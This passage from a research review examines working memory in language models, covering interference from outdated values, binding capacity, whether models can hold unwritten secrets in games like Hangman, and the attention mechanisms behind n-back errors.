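Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner control in *When Context Changes*. Their prompts assign several values to one variable. In a second copy of each prompt, they renamed the variable in every assignment except the last. The copy has the same values on the same lines, but the variable in the question has no earlier values to compete with the last one.

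Without competing values, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect. With two old values, it was right 91% of the time in prompts of 20 lines and 70% of the time in prompts of 80 lines. With eight old values, its accuracy fell to 51% and 38%. Competition lowered accuracy the most, and longer text lowered it further. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o was far less affected by competition, with only seven errors in 50 prompts that each had 64 old values, but all seven were old values too.

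These results also distinguish resistance to interference from context window length, because all of the prompts fit inside the window. Wang and Sun gave each model an endurance score, calculated as the area under its accuracy curve with the number of updates on a logarithmic scale. Among 30 open models, the larger ones had higher scores, while window length made no detectable difference. Size and window length together explained only 26% of the variation in scores.

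Two-thirds of the models had nearly the same window length, between 128,000 and 131,000 tokens, so this sample was unlikely to reveal an effect of window length. Models with the same window still differed greatly in endurance. Model size is also hard to interpret, because mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, often did no better than much smaller models that use all of theirs.

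### Telling a model to forget

People can partly discard information when told to. Wang and Sun tested this in models by inserting an instruction, late in the stream, to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates per key, this raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Models often wrongly answered with a value that came just before the instruction.

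Another prompt asked the model to first work out which part of the stream mattered. Models correctly identified the very end as the place to find the answer, but still gave old values. This makes misunderstanding of the task a less likely explanation than it was for n-back.

A fake conversation worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values and an invented reply 120 updates before the end, then presented the remaining updates as a new request. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. Accuracy still fell as updates accumulated. The reset also makes the model give less weight to everything before it, including facts the model may need later.

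Guo and colleagues found that clearer wording can prevent many errors. In 600 of their dialogues, the user mentions an old preference again near the end and says they are still thinking about it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current preference in only 12% of these dialogues, and GPT-4o in 80%. When the user instead described the old preference as an earlier choice that was no longer current, the figures rose to 63% and 99%. Many of the errors therefore came from an ambiguous prompt, since a reader could take the original sentence as a change of mind.

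Interference remained in the weaker model even without the ambiguity. Guo and colleagues moved a clearly outdated mention closer to the question and kept the rest of the dialogue the same. Qwen2.5-7B's share of outdated answers rose from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position.

### First values against last values

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used the same kind of stream, with 46 keys and between 3 and 300 values per key. In one condition, the model had to give the last value of each key, which tests proactive interference. In the other, it had to give the first value, which tests retroactive interference. For the three keys above, the last values are seascape, hammer and dune, and the first values are Braque, hook remover and moraine. Both conditions use identical streams, so neither length nor the number of competing values can explain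 a difference between them.

All 39 models with complete data recalled first values more accurately than last values. On average, they gave 96% of first values correctly at 50 values per key and 25% at 300. For last values, accuracy fell from 94% at 3 values per key to 3% at 300. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in comparable experiments with people, where new information disrupts old information more than old information disrupts new.

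Chattaraj and Raj summed up each model's performance in two endurance scores, one for first values and one for last values, each with a maximum of about 188. The gap between the two scores averaged about 70 points but varied widely across models. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 on first values and 22 on last values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Claude models had the six smallest gaps.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them, whereas few tokens follow the late ones. All the models they tested, including the Claude models, share this feature. The architecture may contribute to a preference for early values, but it evidently doesn't determine how strong that preference is.

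The two scores were only weakly correlated across models (r = 0.21). If a single memory capacity limited both kinds of recall, models that score high on one should usually score high on the other. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that the two tests probably involve different mechanisms. However, with 39 models the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so the true correlation could be moderate. They also acknowledge that one process with two bottlenecks could produce the same results.

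Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. GPT-5 and o1 share the top score for first values, 186.4, but at 300 values per key GPT-5's accuracy is 38% and o1's is 100%. The paper's formula would give GPT-5 only about 182 even if it had been perfect at every lower load. Llama 3.2 3B has 0% accuracy at 3 values per key and 76% at 300, which makes no sense as a memory result and looks more like a problem with the format of its answers. Five models from three companies have the same first-value score, 162.5, although each test session used a new random stream.

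The results on model size have a similar problem. Size explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% in last-value scores, which seems to conflict with the size effect that Wang and Sun found. But Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the size of commercial models, and they list GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters, the same as GPT-5. Wang and Sun limited their analysis to open models, so their result is more trustworthy. The two studies agree on window length, which explained almost none of the variation in first-value scores.

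The advantage for first values is the study's firmest result, because it appears in every model and is usually large. Interference may not explain all of it. Of the errors on last values, 42.5% were responses with no value, and 56% were earlier values of the right key. At 200 or more values per key, the same model could score above 85% in one session and below 5% in the next. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early and late values compete for attention, and that one or the other dominates. Scores could split in a similar way if a model sometimes did the wrong task for a whole session.

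The studies also disagree about which old values models give by mistake. Chattaraj and Raj found that at low loads the errors came mostly from early in the stream. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B instead always chose the more recent of two old values, and chose the most recent of eight 44% of the time. Wang and Sun found that the errors were recent values at low loads and early ones at high loads. A general preference for early information therefore can't account for all the errors.

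### Remembering many bindings at once

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests whether a model can recall one entity's task from a prompt that lists a number of entities, each with a single-word task. The tasks never change, and the competition comes from the other entities, much as it came from the other words on the list in Oberauer's experiments with people.

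Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the load at which recall falls halfway from a model's score with a single binding to the chance level of 4%. For a model that recalls a single binding 94% of the time, that is the number of bindings at which it is right 49% of the time. In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, this half-recall load followed a power law:

half-recall load = c × (number of parameters)^0.82

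where c is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the load by about 1.8. The estimate is rough, because the models come from only four families and the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25. A twelfth model never fell to the halfway point within the range of the test, which ended at 64 bindings.

A coarser test of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters gave different results. In the Pythia family, a 29-fold increase in size, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, made almost no difference to the limit, which was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 bindings in order of model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the limit rose from 3 bindings at 0.5 billion parameters to 24, the test's maximum, at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion.

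Training is a plausible reason for the contrast. Models from before 2023 had a median limit of 3 bindings, and newer models had a median of 16. But among the small models in the power-law analysis, the age of the training method had no detectable effect after controlling for size. Only three of those 11 models were newer, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect.

#### When even one binding suffers

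Ravulapalli and Chadha also put 256 tokens of unrelated filler between the list and the question. Across 12 models, the filler lowered recall of a single binding by a median of 14 percentage points. The loss was 2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 54 in Pythia-410M. A model recalling a single binding has no other entities to confuse it with, so part of the loss is unrelated to how many bindings the model can handle.

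Whether filler appears to reduce a model's capacity can depend on the baseline used. Suppose that chance is 4% and a model recalls one binding 94% of the time and eight bindings 49% of the time. Its half-recall load is eight, because 49% is halfway between 94% and chance. If filler then removes a third of the model's performance above chance at every load, recall falls to 64% for one binding and 34% for eight. Measured against the new one-binding score, the half-recall load is still eight, since 34% is halfway between 64% and 4%. Measured against the original halfway mark of 49%, capacity has shrunk, even though extra bindings reduce performance above chance by the same proportion as before.

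The same discrepancy appears in the real data. The models kept a median of 54% of their capacity after the filler when measured against the original starting point, and 96% when measured against the new one. For someone choosing a model for a task, the model's actual recall at the task's load and text length is more useful than either figure.

### Whether a gradual decline is a capacity

In most of these experiments, recall gets steadily worse as competing information is added, so the researcher has to decide what level of decline marks the limit of capacity. Psychologists who think human working memory draws on a shared resource, rather than a fixed number of slots, also expect a gradual decline in people. The point where recall has fallen halfway can still be a useful summary, but it shouldn't be read as the number of items a model can hold.

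The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. Suppose model A reaches its halfway point at 20 bindings and model B at 10, but A's recall falls more gradually. With slopes in the range that Ravulapalli and Chadha measured, B could keep 90% of its single-binding performance up to about three bindings, and A only up to about two. A would have twice B's capacity measured at the halfway point, but would be the worse choice for tasks where few errors are acceptable.

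Wang and Sun did find one case that looks like a hard limit. When they presented all the values of one key together, then all the values of the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a number of updates that differed between models, then dropped almost to zero. According to the page for the test's dataset, *PI-LLM Bench*, by giantfish-fly, most models with fewer than 600 billion parameters fail this version of the test after 50 to 100 updates per key.

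But the same models declined gradually when the order was mixed. If a store of fixed size caused the failures, it's unclear why grouping the stream by key should make the decline abrupt. The order also changes where the answers are. In the grouped version, the last value of the first key is followed by the complete lists for 45 other keys, so later information can interfere with it too.

Wang and Sun argue for a single limited resource, because accuracy fell in a similar way when they increased the number of updates, the number of keys or the length of each value. They lengthened values by joining several words together, and with ten words per value, every model was right less than 40% of the time. Wang and Sun compare the effect of length with the human tendency to remember fewer long words than short ones.

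A simpler possible explanation is that the model had to reproduce the whole value exactly. If it got each word right 90% of the time, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, even without a shared resource. Similar curves are weak evidence of a common cause, just as Miller's recurring sevens were. Ravulapalli and Chadha more cautiously treat working memory as a family of tasks that need not share one capacity.

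Training can also raise the limit. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a transformer with only 5 million parameters directly on their task, and it learned to handle about 3.7 bindings. The power law would predict 0.14 for a model of that size, although they measured the two figures differently and the law was never meant to apply to models that small. The result suggests that a pretrained model's poor score does not necessarily reflect a limit of the architecture.

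### The missing human participants

Both interference studies draw conclusions about how models differ from people, but neither tested people. Wang and Sun rely on earlier research, mainly a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg, for the claim that human recall stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference. The dataset page lists human accuracy on the test as above 99% and cites the paper for the procedure, but the paper reports no human experiment.

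The figure is believable only if people can look back at the text. Someone with the text in front of them could look for the last line that begins "visual art" and would rarely get it wrong, but this would test patience more than memory. If the pairs appeared one at a time and then vanished, nobody who can hold three to five chunks could report the latest values of 46 keys. A fair comparison would have to establish which situation is closer to that of a model with the whole stream in its context window.

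Chattaraj and Raj's claim that models reverse the human pattern has a similar weakness. In the human experiments they cite, people typically learn a set of pairs and then a second set with the same cues, not 300 successive values for each of 46 categories. Chattaraj and Raj themselves note that which kind of interference is stronger in people depends on the procedure, and that proactive interference can be the stronger kind after long practice with the earlier material. Models do differ in how well they recall first and last values, but the evidence doesn't establish that this is the opposite of human memory.

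### Newer models

In their first experiments, finished in May 2025, Wang and Sun found little benefit from written reasoning. In three out of four comparisons, a reasoning model did no better than its ordinary counterpart, though the reasoning models often reached their output limit at around 100 updates per key. The 2026 version of *Unable to Forget* reports the same decline in reasoning models with no output limit. The dataset page describes GPT-5 and Grok-4 as failing in the same way.

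Guo and colleagues got very different results when they asked about one item at a time. Their hardest dialogues had 384 exchanges, in which a single item, such as the room for a meeting, had 256 old values before its current one. They compared these dialogues with others of about the same length in which the item had no old values.

| Model | Correct with 256 old values | Correct with no old values |
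|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 36 | 34 to 36 of 36 |
| GPT-4o | 3 or 4 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The three successful models reasoned at length before answering, whereas Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o could write at most one sentence of reasoning. The improvement may therefore come from reasoning, better training or both. GPT-4o still gave an old value in 32 of 36 dialogues when allowed one sentence of reasoning.

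GPT-5's perfect score is compatible with its poor results on 46 keys. Llama 4 Maverick, too, could find the last of many values for two keys but not for all 46. Hundreds of old values for one item are no longer enough to cause errors in the stronger models, but GPT-5 still had difficulty reporting on dozens of items at once. The newer GPT-6 Astra gave the current value in all 50 dialogues that Guo and colleagues used it to check, but these had at most four old values each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still often failed on long logs in which each update depended on earlier ones, so that the model had to work out the current value as well as find it.

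## Tests of whether a model can keep something in mind without writing it down

In n-back, digit span and the key-value streams, a model can look up the answer in its context window. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real test of working memory must use information that never appears in the text.

Games in which a player keeps a secret can test this kind of memory. If a player thinks of a number and answers questions about it without writing it down, the number must be stored outside the conversation. Huang and colleagues designed three such games and concluded that current models cannot retain a secret they haven't written down. Other researchers have looked inside models and found unwritten content that affects what the models write later.

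### Thinking of a number from 1 to 10

In the simplest game, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a reply confirms that the model has one, the user asks "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" Separate runs begin the same way but ask about 2, 3, and so on up to 10. Huang and colleagues ran each question 200 times and recorded how often the model said "yes".

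For an honest player who has picked a number, the ten chances of a "yes" must add up to 1. Such a player says "yes" to a question about 7 exactly when the number is 7, so the chance of a "yes" to 7 equals the chance of having picked 7. The same is true of every other number. Since the player always picks exactly one of the ten, those chances sum to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

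The sum is still 1 if the player favours some numbers. For example, a player who picks 7 in half of the runs and 3 in the other half says "yes" to each of those numbers 50% of the time. The player only has to answer truthfully and pick the number before hearing the question.

Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, had a sum of 0, and four more had sums of at most 0.05. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, while the May and November 2024 versions had sums of 0. In the Llama 3.1 family, the sums were 0.98 for the 8B model, 0.465 for the 70B model and 1.195 for the 405B model. Models trained to reason in writing did not do reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 had a sum of 0.64, and o4-mini had a sum of 0.03.

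A sum of 0 means that the model answered "no" to every number, including any it might have picked. A strong bias toward "no" would produce this result whether or not the model had picked a number. Huang and colleagues suspect such a bias, because a single guess is right only one time in ten. Unlike d', the sum does not correct for a preference for one answer.

A sum near 1 doesn't prove that the model stored a number either. A model could also reach it by saying "yes" at random to a tenth of the questions, or by always saying "yes" to 7 and "no" to everything else. GPT-4o's answers resembled the second case, with "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. People also tend to choose 7 when asked for a number.

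Its sum was also close to 1 for only some ranges of numbers, whereas a stored number would give a sum of 1 for every range.

| Range | GPT-4o's sum |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.6 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.025 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.085 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 30 | 0 |

GPT-4o's "yes" answers were spread over several numbers, which is a further reason to doubt that they came from a stored number. The opening text is the same in every run, and a transformer computes practically the same activations from the same text, because chance enters only when the system picks the next token. A number stored in those activations would therefore be the same in every run, so at least some of the spread must have arisen when GPT-4o answered.

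### Two longer games

In the second game, the model claims to have an object in mind and answers up to 250 questions about it. The game ends early if no object fits all the answers, for example because the model has said that the object is both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of its 200 games. GPT-4o mini lasted about 41 questions and completed none.

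Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object. A player who has an object in mind only has to compare it with the one in the question, but a player who doesn't has to check each answer against all the earlier ones.

Their control experiments only partly support this. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, it completed 21% of games, and when they also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, 27.5%. The model still failed nearly three-quarters of the games when it had nothing to remember. Even rare errors also lead to many failed games, since a player who got just one question in 200 wrong would fail about 70% of games of this length.

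The third game is based on a mind-reading trick. The model thinks of four numbers and rearranges them in its head as the user instructs. Here is one possible game:

| Instruction | Numbers in mind |
|---|---|
| Think of four numbers | 5 2 8 3 |
| Add the same four at the end | 5 2 8 3 5 2 8 3 |
| Move the first number to the end | 2 8 3 5 2 8 3 5 |
| Move the first three into the middle | 5 2 2 8 3 8 3 5 |
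| Set the first number aside | 2 2 8 3 8 3 5 (5 set aside) |
| Move the first two into the middle | 8 3 2 2 8 3 5 |
| Remove the first three | 2 8 3 5 |
| Move the first number to the end, seven times | 5 2 8 3 |
| Remove the second number, then move the first to the end, three times | 5 |

The last number left always matches the one set aside. After the doubling, the fourth and eighth numbers are the same, and the numbers in those positions still match after the next step. Moving the first three numbers into the middle then brings the fourth to the front and leaves the eighth at the end. The player sets aside the number at the front, and the remaining steps eliminate everything except its match.

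The model must name both numbers, and it passes if they match. Without written reasoning, nine of the 11 scored models passed at most 8 of 150 games. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, passed 39. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 passed all 150 and o3-mini passed 145.

A model could keep the four numbers in mind and still fail this game because it can't do so many rearrangements without writing. A reasoning model can pass without storing the numbers, by waiting until the final question to choose four and then working through the whole trick in writing. It can also pass by naming a number it tends to pick both times. Two-thirds of o1-mini's correct answers involved the number 7.

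### Hangman with and without private notes

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models as the host and split each conversation into several branches after four turns. In one branch, the model had to reveal its word. In each of the others, it had to say whether its word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all fitted the guesses so far. A model passed if it said "yes" only to the word it had revealed and had not given the word away earlier.

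They also used a medical version, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and a student asks about symptoms. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| Game and model | No private store | Private notes | All past reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 76 | 94 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 98 | 82 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 92 | 94 |
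| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 100 | 98 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 70 | 66 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 96 | 54 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 56 | 82 |

Without a private store, models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually answered "no" to every candidate, including the word it revealed in the other branch. GPT-OSS 120B often answered "no" to every condition in the medical game but "yes" to several different words in Hangman. A general bias toward "yes" or "no" therefore doesn't explain all the failures.

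The private notes were a short block of text that the model could see but the user couldn't. After each turn, a separate step rewrote them to record details such as the secret word, the letters guessed and the lives left. When the model itself had to decide whether to update the notes, pass rates in Hangman ranged from 12% to 78%. Qwen3 32B did badly in the medical game even with notes, probably because it tended to reveal the condition during the conversation.

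Four existing memory systems didn't help, with pass rates between 0% and 14% in Hangman. They save what the user and the model have said, but neither has said the secret. One of them, Mem0, recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter h, but not the secret word.

The improvement with notes shows that most of these models understood the games and could answer consistently once they had a secret to consult. It doesn't show that they can hold a word in mind, because the notes put the secret in the context window and the models look it up there, as in n-back. Huang and colleagues' number game has no control comparable to the notes.

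### Whether a secret could be in the cached activations

Baldelli and colleagues also argue mathematically that no agent restricted to the public conversation can play properly. Suppose the board shows six blanks, and both "jungle" and "system" fit the guesses so far. If the player guesses J, a host whose secret word is "jungle" must say yes and a host whose word is "system" must say no. An agent that sees only the conversation has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

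The argument assumes that the secret word could have been different in an otherwise identical conversation. It doesn't apply to a host that always chooses "planet", because all the host's answers fit that word and a player who doesn't know the host always chooses it can't tell which word it is. Real models also favour certain words. GPT-OSS 120B chose "planet" most often, and GPT-OSS 20B most often chose "python".

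The same reasoning applies to cached activations. The model computes them from the conversation, so they can't contain a choice that is independent of the text, but they could contain one that depends on the text in a way no player could work out. For example, the choice could be one word if the model's first reply began with "Great" and another if it began with "Sure". The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a model can store a secret choice in its cached activations, and only experiments can show whether models do.

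Models can hold a secret word in their activations if training supplies it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test on 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give clues about a different secret word without ever using it. The test used only the activations for two formatting tokens at the start of each of the model's turns. In 17 versions, the secret word was among the top four words for at least one group of activations that the original model lacked. However, these models didn't have to choose a word or remember their choice, because training had put the word into their parameters.

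### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse provides evidence that a model can work out content during a task and use it before writing it down. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found activity representing the words "rabbit" and "habit", and the model then ended the line with "rabbit". When they added activity for a different word at the line break in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

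The planned word had to get from the forward pass at the line break to later passes. It wasn't in the text, so the cached activations must have carried it. This is direct evidence that models can keep information they haven't written down, although the plan has to last for only one line.

Other models do this much less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In all three, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, more easily in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations to see whether the rhyme changed, and found that only Gemma 3 27B depended on them. The other models had this information at the line break too, but went on using the rhyme word in the first line, which was still in their context window.

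*What's the plan?* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which the activations must both lead to the planned word and make the words before it fit better. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied a similar standard to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In simple sentences, models that planned to write "accountant" had activations for that word that caused them to write "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability increased with model size. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

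### Holding a concept on request

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, reports an experiment in which models had to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The researchers compared each model's activations with a pattern they had previously recorded for that word. In every model tested, the match was stronger when the prompt said to think about the word than when it said not to. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence.

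The same study found some evidence that models can carry content from one turn to the next. The researchers made the model respond to a sentence with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally, it said the word was an accident. When they added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before the forced word, the model more often said it had meant it. Adding the pattern to the later question instead didn't have a similar effect, so the model's answer about its intention evidently depended on activations from before its reply. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models, and the researchers describe such abilities as highly unreliable.

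Anthropic's follow-up, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), has the test most similar to the number game. The user asks Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the researchers could read "soccer" from the activations. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with an equally strong pattern for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

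*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, the method used to read the activations. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. It averages over a thousand sample texts to separate a general readiness to write the word from the effect of one particular prompt.

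The sport experiment tests for an unwritten choice much more directly than the number game, because it doesn't depend on how willing the model is to say "yes". But the reading was taken just before the answer, so Claude could have chosen the sport at the last moment. None of these experiments shows that a model keeps a choice. That would require finding the choice when the model claims to have made it, continuing the conversation for several turns, and checking that changing the original activations changes the later answers.

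Claude could also hold content in mind while doing something else. It was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither number was in the prompt or the copied sentence. In a similar test with citrus fruits, the activations contained "orange", but the prompt had named citrus fruits, so the model could have looked the topic up again at each token instead of retaining it.

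Anthropic found that the patterns the lens detects cover only a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed the most active patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero. Silent reasoning evidently depends on a small part of the model's activity. The few dozen concepts should not be compared with the three to five chunks that people can hold, because the lens can list "orange" and "fruits" separately when a person would treat them as one idea, and its basic form misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

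### When the system deletes the reasoning

Reasoning models can also keep a secret by writing it in reasoning that the user doesn't see. As of late 2025, however, standard chat interfaces deleted this reasoning between turns, so the model could lose the secret. Baldelli and colleagues saw this happen when they played Hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025. A summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY", and it displayed six blanks. When the user asked whether there was an A, the new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A.

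GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered the question about the letter A as if they had a word in mind. When the user asked them to be completely honest, all three models admitted that no word had been written down. This admission is weak evidence about their activations, because the user asked only about the visible conversation and suggested the answer.

Deleting the reasoning removes both the written word and any traces of it in later activations. Gemini wrote the blanks while "GALAXY" was in its context, so the activations for the blanks may have contained such traces. Once a system takes the reasoning out of the conversation, it has to recompute the activations for everything that followed without that word. The only information left about the word is in the visible reply, which in this case showed that it had six letters, as "JUNGLE" also does.

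Keeping all the reasoning solved most of the problem in Hangman, but it used about ten times as much text as the private notes, which were usually under 100 tokens.

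## What happens inside a model during an n-back test

The 15 pretrained models that Gong tested wrongly labeled most of the nearby lures as matches at 2-back, although the letters were still in the context window. Researchers can't tell what went wrong from the models' answers alone, but they can record and alter every number that a transformer computes.

Suppose a model doing 2-back has read T, R, K, T. The letter two places back is R, so the correct answer is "no match", and the first T makes the second one a lure. There are two main explanations for why a model might answer "match". On the precision account, an attention head that should pick out R can't sharply separate neighbouring positions, so some of its weight lands on the T next to R. On the interference account, the head attends to R, but traces of other recent letters, including T, have mixed into the vector the model uses to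 decide. Sharper attention should prevent the error if the precision account is right, whereas removing the traces of other letters should work better if the interference account is right.

### Spread-out attention in small transformers

The precision account comes from Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They trained small transformers only on n-back. Their main model had one layer with one attention head. They left out the feed-forward block, the part of an ordinary layer that processes each position's vector separately, so that the model had to rely on attention. For each n, they trained 50 copies on 800 sequences of 24 letters.

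At the start of training, the head spread its attention weight almost evenly over the letters so far. As training went on, more of the weight shifted to the letter n places back, and accuracy rose with it. But accuracy ended up lower for larger n.

Gong and Zhang measured how spread out the attention was by its entropy:

entropy = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + …)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights on the different letters. If one letter gets all the weight, the entropy is 0. It is about 0.69 when two letters share the weight equally, and about 3.18 when 24 letters do. The total over all positions in a sequence rose with n while accuracy fell, so Gong and Zhang suggested that spread-out attention might cause the capacity limit.

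This evidence is only a correlation, and a model that has learned a task poorly might have both unfocused attention and low accuracy. Most of the models with two layers or several heads scored above 95% at every n from 1 to 3. Gong and Zhang took the slight declines in these models' accuracy as a sign that the limit is inherent in transformers. They cautioned, however, that such simple models are hard to compare with pretrained ones and that the amount of training data might matter.

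Gong later trained small transformers on as many as 960,000 fresh sequences. Those with two layers and a residual stream showed no decline up to 6-back. The slight declines found in 2024 may therefore have come from too little training or from other simplifications in the earlier models.

### Why one layer can't compare two letters directly

Suppose that a head always gives half its weight to the current letter and half to the letter n places back. Its output is the average of the two letters' vectors. In the one-layer model, the decision is a weighted sum of the numbers in that output, which amounts to giving each letter a fixed number of points and averaging them. If T is worth 6 points and K is worth 2, the possible scores are as follows:

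| Letter n places back | Current letter | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | match | 6 |
| K | K | match | 2 |
| T | K | no match | 4 |
| K | T | no match | 4 |

No cut-off puts both matches on one side and both non-matches on the other. Changing the points wouldn't help, because the points for the two matches always add up to the same total as the points for the two non-matches. This head therefore can't do the task, even though it finds the right letter perfectly.

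A one-layer model can get around this only by changing where it attends based on the letters. Attention scores depend on both the current letter and the earlier one, so a head can give the earlier letter more weight when the two are the same. That weight then indicates whether the letters match. Gong checked this in 720 trained one-layer models by replacing their attention with a fixed mix of the current letter and the letter n places back. Sensitivity (d') dropped to within 0.07 of zero at every n.

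In a two-layer model, the first layer can copy the letter from n positions earlier into the vector at the current position. That vector then contains both letters, so the second attention layer or a feed-forward block can compare them without competition from the rest of the sequence. Gong's two-layer models had a d' between 4.5 and 7.8 at every n, while the d' of the one-layer models fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back.

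The second layer helped only if the model could pick out a letter at a particular distance. ALiBi, one method of marking positions, lowers a letter's attention score steadily the further back it is. A head can use this to favour recent letters, but not to pick the one exactly three places back. Two-layer models with ALiBi, or with no position marking at all, stayed between 1.3 and 1.8.

Gong also found that blurred positions didn't explain the decline even in the one-layer models. If they did, the correct distance's lead in attention score over neighbouring distances should shrink as n grows. Instead, the lead rose from 4.5 at 1-back to 6.7 at 5-back before falling to 3.6 at 6-back, and it didn't predict how often a model mistook lures for matches. Sharpening attention lowered d' at 1-back from 2.70 to 2.20, because these models worked out the answer partly from the weight on other letters,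 the same spread of attention that Gong and Zhang had blamed for the decline.

### Overlapping letters in pretrained models

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that a two-layer transformer can be trained to solve working memory tasks perfectly, so the architecture is capable of them. But a varied set of models pretrained on ordinary text got worse as the memory load grew, and their errors were biased toward recent items.

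Xiong and colleagues concluded that pretrained models encode several items in overlapping patterns and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to read out the right one, rather than simply copying it from the context. For example, if the vector at the current position contains a strong trace of R and a weaker trace of T, a later layer that compares it with the current letter, T, may detect enough similarity for the model to wrongly answer "match". Performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the identity of the items, which suggests that these traces cause errors.

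Gong points out that much of this evidence would also fit the precision account, since imprecise attention would bias errors toward neighbouring items too. Attention averaged over many trials peaks at the target and puts some weight on its neighbours, but the average doesn't show where attention went on the trials the model got wrong. Gong therefore looked at those trials separately.

### Where attention goes when a model makes a mistake

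Gong used activation patching to find the attention heads that matter for n-back. The model processes two sequences that differ only in the target letter, so the correct answer is "match" for one and "no match" for the other. The researcher then copies one head's output from the first run into the second. If this moves the model's answer toward that of the first run, the head is important for the task. One head usually dominated, and at 2-back it alone restored 16% to 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

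Gong then recorded where the five most important heads attended. The heads counted as having located the target if the target's line in the prompt, which held the letter and its answer, received at least as much attention as the line before and the line after. The table gives medians across models for 2-back to 4-back, excluding GPT-2 Large, whose main heads attended to none of these lines.

| Type of trial | Heads located the target |
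|---|---|
| match, correctly reported | 88% to 91% |
| non-match, correctly reported | about 25% |
| match, missed | 84% to 93% |
| lure, wrongly reported as a match | 4% to 9% |

When a model missed a match, its attention heads had nearly always attended to the target. According to a classifier trained on the heads' outputs, those outputs already indicated the wrong answer in 41% to 57% of the misses, even though the heads had attended to the target. In another 27% to 43%, the outputs indicated the right answer, but later layers lost it.

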